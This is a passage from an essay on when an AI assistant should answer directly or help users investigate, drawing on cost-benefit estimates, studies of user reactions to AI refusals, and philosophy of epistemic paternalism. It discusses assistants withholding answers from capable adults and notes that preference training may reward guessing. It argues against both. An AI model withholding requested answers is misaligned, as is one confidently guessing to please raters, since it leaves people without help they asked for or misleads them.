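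A political answer can also affect people who didn't ask for it, because an assistant that recommends a position could push millions of voters the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a tension between what individual users prefer and what is good for a society's knowledge, and acknowledges that users may find extra context irrelevant or pedantic. Three paragraphs of arguments for and against rent control may help an undecided voter, but they would annoy someone who only wanted to know what the term means.

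Suppose exchanging an unsuitable car would cost the buyer $3,000. At the original error rates, investigation would save an average of $105 and take $45 worth of time. It would also help the buyer find out what they want from a car. But people don't necessarily explore widely on their own. *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* (Selker and Wu, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five people researched cars with Google, with ChatGPT 3.5 and with both. After using only Google, at least two of them justified their final choices partly by the brands that they or their families had owned. The experiment can't show which tool is better now, because the model is long out of date and participants shopped for a different imaginary lifestyle with each tool. A current assistant could put prices, safety ratings and running costs into one table and leave the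 test drives to the buyer.

A patient who reads medical research without training to decide about surgery may make more errors than the assistant would, even though the much higher stakes seem to favor investigation. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a doctor who catches 90% of its errors would reduce the error rate to 1%, which few patients could achieve by reading. The patient's own investigation is more useful for questions that depend on them, such as how much pain they would put up with to avoid the risks of an operation.

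Patients may not seek this check on their own. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Kapania and others in which users in India often treated AI judgments as correct regardless of the stakes. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. If people trust AI as readily about surgery as about a quiz, the assistant should suggest consulting the doctor without waiting to be asked.

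The value of investigating can vary between steps of a student's assignment. A nursing student who calculates doses will have to do it again on a ward, so they gain a lot from the practice, and giving them the answer would defeat the purpose of the exercise. The same student gains very little from formatting references by hand.

Learning to do a weekly task can be worthwhile even when each occasion is trivial. Suppose an office worker spends 15 minutes every Friday getting an assistant to reconcile two spreadsheets, and could do it in 5 minutes after learning how. That saves 10 minutes a week, so the worker would recover 90 minutes of learning time in nine weeks. If the assistant can write a program that does the job automatically, most of this benefit disappears, but somebody still has to notice when the program goes wrong.

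### Mixing answers with investigation

An assistant can often give a user some of the benefit of an investigation by adding a sentence or two to its answer. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage. The assistant could recommend one, then add that the strongest argument against it is the penalty for ending the loan early. A homeowner who expects to move next year will see that the recommendation doesn't suit them. Reading the addition might take 20 seconds of the homeowner's time, worth about 17 cents. If it lowers the chance of acting on an error by one percentage point, it is worth reading whenever the error would cost more than about $17.

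Some evidence supports including arguments for the other side. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions that the model got wrong. But on a settled question, such as whether the moon landings happened, presenting the strongest opposing argument may do more harm than good. Churina and colleagues cite research in which repeating a false claim made people rate it as more accurate.

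An assistant can also ask for the user's own view before answering. A mechanic who suspects the fuel pump can say so, and the assistant can then explain whether the symptoms fit. Someone who has already committed to an answer can at least compare it with the AI's. This might prevent some of the mistakes seen in the experiments on film details, where people with access to an AI gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

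The evidence for this order is weaker, since asking people for their views along the way had no clear lasting benefit in the Althea experiment. Asking is also pointless for someone who has no view yet. It seems most useful for professionals, who often know something the assistant doesn't.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies several ways an assistant can hand a judgment back to the user. The assistant can ask "What matters most to you here?", say that the decision is the user's, or suggest talking to someone who knows them. Asking the question is probably the most useful, because the user's reply can change the advice, while telling users that a decision is theirs doesn't help them make it.

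### When the assistant doesn't know

If an assistant isn't sure of an answer, it can guess, or admit that it doesn't know and help the person investigate. Under the original assumptions about checking and investigating, with $200 at stake, guessing is better if the guess has less than about a 32% chance of being wrong. With $1,000 at stake, the limit falls to about 11%. These figures overstate the case for investigating, because a question that is hard for the assistant may be hard for the person too. Guessing and saying how uncertain the guess is may work better than either option, if the person then checks more carefully.

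Some systems can decline to answer without estimating how likely they are to be wrong. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) considers a sales manager who asks which store sold the most of a product last week. If a language model writes the database query, the manager may get a wrong result that looks exactly like a right one. In Wu's design, the model only works out what the manager is asking and phrases the reply. The system states the question it is about to answer, the manager confirms it, and a fixed program looks up the result. If the program can't handle the question, the system declines and suggests similar ones it can answer.

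This prevents the language model from inventing a sales figure, but the manager could still confirm the wrong question. It works only for questions that someone has set the program up to handle. Wu led work on a system of this kind at Apple but gives no accuracy figures.

People don't give an assistant much credit for admitting it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 US adults an AI's replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were correct and some were wrong. In four of the five groups, other replies said that the AI was unable to answer, with or without a brief reason. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, then refusals.

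On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones, but still near the middle of the scale on average. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know is wrong to no answer.

Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when the AI refused only 2 of the 18 questions. When it refused 4, a reason made no clear difference (1.24 without and 1.41 with). Refusing some questions also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues point out that training a model on people's preferences could therefore reward guessing. Someone who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 might prefer the wrong answer "State College" to an admission of uncertainty.

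Refusals did not clearly lower people's overall rating of the AI, however, so companies may lose less by allowing them than the ratings of single replies suggest. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred an AI that never refused. They were also less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so an assistant that always answers could mislead them more easily than other users.

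The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. The refusals also didn't include partial answers or suggest where to look. An assistant could admit that it doesn't know and still help the person find out, for example by saying, "I can't find this year's deadline. Last year's was April 15, and the county clerk can confirm the new one."

### Whether an assistant owes people an answer

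An accountant who asks for a tax rate and gets "What do you think affects the rate?" has good reason to be annoyed. A capable adult can decide what is worth learning. The objection from paternalism is that the assistant owes such a person the answer they asked for, even if an investigation would do them more good.

*Paternalism* (Dworkin, 1971) defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's own good, and examines John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good is never enough to justify compulsion. An assistant that withholds an answer doesn't compel anyone, since the accountant can look up the rate elsewhere. But withholding it may still be what philosophers call epistemic paternalism, which is interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe.

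Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991, using American trials as his example. Judges sometimes keep evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors may give it too much weight. Goldman argued that such interference can be justified when it leads people to more true beliefs and fewer false ones, and when we have reason to think the person controlling the evidence is an expert. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, notes that Goldman himself saw the defendant, rather than the jurors, as the main beneficiary. The example is therefore weak support for withholding an answer from someone who is deciding about their own life.

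Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives a broader defense in *Epistemic Paternalism*, arguing that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they can see why others need help with it but not why they do. If that is right, offering an investigation won't be enough, because many who would benefit will turn it down.

In this account, as set out in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (Croce, 2018), interference is justified if it meets two conditions. First, the evidence must suggest that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. Second, reasons of other kinds, such as time and money, must not count against the interference.

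An assistant that withheld answers from adults in general would fail both tests. The evidence doesn't show that nearly everyone would benefit, since even hints didn't raise the Turkish students' exam grades. Investigating usually takes longer, too, which is a reason against it. The second test is arguably too strict, because it would let ten wasted seconds outweigh a large gain in knowledge. As Croce reports, Ahlstrom-Vij admits that strong reasons to interfere can sometimes outweigh a weak reason not to.

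The rule at the start of this section avoids that problem by weighing the time against the benefit. But it only estimates what would be good for a person and doesn't settle who should decide.

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock argues that epistemic paternalism faces a dilemma. If better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same defense. If they are valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why that value should override someone's decision not to pursue them.

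One reply, which Croce attributes to Pritchard, is that losing a little autonomy now can give a person more later. This helps explain why a teacher might withhold the tools for solving a geometry problem so that a student develops analytical skills. It doesn't help much with the accountant's case, because working out a tax rate won't give the accountant more autonomy later.

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, makes the more practical objection that it is hard to improve someone's inquiry without consulting them. Suppose you overhear a woman in a library say that she wants to read about the Vietnam War, and you hide an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. Her interests may shift as she reads, perhaps to war photography or life in wartime Saigon, and the book might have been a good introduction to one of those. This fits Bates's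 account of how questions change during a search. You could have found out what she wanted by talking to her, and an assistant can easily ask its user.

### Offering an investigation or imposing one

Simpson would describe asking the woman in the library what she wants and offering her advice as collaborative help rather than interference. But in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson argues for requiring consent instead of consultation, since someone can consult you, hear you refuse, and interfere anyway. An assistant does this when it asks "Would you like to work this out yourself?" and responds to "no" with another hint.

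Jackson also points out that interference comes in degrees. Telling someone a fact they didn't ask for or handing them a book is very mild. Deliberately leaving out facts to lead them to a conclusion is more serious, and lies and threats are worse still. An offer to investigate, placed below an answer, is mild. Withholding the answer is more serious, especially if the assistant hides that it could have answered.

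Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, gives a reason to care about such secrecy. A doctor who favors an operation might say that 99% of patients survive, rather than that 1% die, to steer the patient toward it. The patient could reasonably object, because the doctor could have recommended the operation openly. In Kitsik's view, people have a claim to govern how they form their beliefs, and steering them covertly when open persuasion is available can violate that claim. This counts against the doctor's approach but doesn't always make it wrong overall.

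Kitsik argues that a listener couldn't reasonably object when someone rounds off the time without asking permission, so this wouldn't condemn ordinary conversation. An assistant doesn't avoid the problem by answering directly, because direct answers also leave things out. An assistant that omits a treatment because it expects the patient to overreact interferes more than one that openly recommends trying a problem alone first.

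Some interruptions serve a person's own goals. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) adapts a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman in which someone boards the wrong train and a bystander drags them off. It counts this as a form of assistance, but warns against concluding that AI systems should act paternalistically. If a request rests on a mistake, an assistant can point out the mistake and let the user decide what to do.

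These arguments support giving capable adults the answer when they ask for it, if the assistant has one, and also offering to help them investigate. The librarians' debate settled close to this position. However, people who need help may still refuse it. *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology* (Pang, 2024) discusses Kengo Miyazono's proposal to nudge people toward better beliefs, as a weaker form of paternalism. For example, an assistant could show the evidence first and put the answer one click away. It should tell users that it is doing this, to meet Kitsik's objection, and let them turn the feature off.

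Withholding an answer is easier to defend when the person has agreed to it. Jackson suggests that students may consent to some interference when they enroll in a course, so a school's tutor can insist on hints where a general assistant shouldn't. People can also make such agreements with themselves. Suppose a woman preparing for an exam tells her assistant on Monday to give only hints, then types "just tell me" on Thursday night. The assistant could remind her once of Monday's request, then give her the answer if she still wants it.

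### People short of time, literacy or access to experts

The rule works badly if w is simply a person's wage. Someone earning $12 an hour should then investigate whenever an error would cost more than about $514, while someone earning $120 an hour should do so only above about $5,143. Poorer people would therefore have to investigate more often than richer people. But someone with two jobs and small children may have no spare time, and a $500 loss could mean missing the rent. Both w and L should reflect what time and money are worth to that person.

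Reading difficulties change the other numbers. A person who struggles with official letters might need four hours to investigate a question about their benefits, and could still misunderstand the rules. If so, both t and r_I are high, and a direct answer in plain words is far more useful than a list of sources. But the same person is less able to check the answer, so r_A is higher too. The assistant could help by quoting the one sentence in the letter that matters, or by giving the phone number of an office where someone will explain the letter.

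Access to experts also matters. The advice to "see a doctor" may mean a short drive for one patient and two days' travel for another. Without the assistant, the second patient may have only a neighbor's guess to rely on. If that guess would be wrong 30% of the time, an answer that is wrong 10% of the time is a large improvement, though still a poor substitute for a doctor. The assistant should explain what the patient can do at home and which symptoms would make the journey worthwhile.

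Pang argues that the usual worries about consent overlook people whom society has shut out of knowledge, and that some epistemic paternalism could help them. This argument supports volunteering information more than it supports withholding answers. Someone who asks how to repay a benefit overpayment may not know that they can appeal. An assistant can explain how to repay it, then mention that they may be able to appeal and give the deadline.
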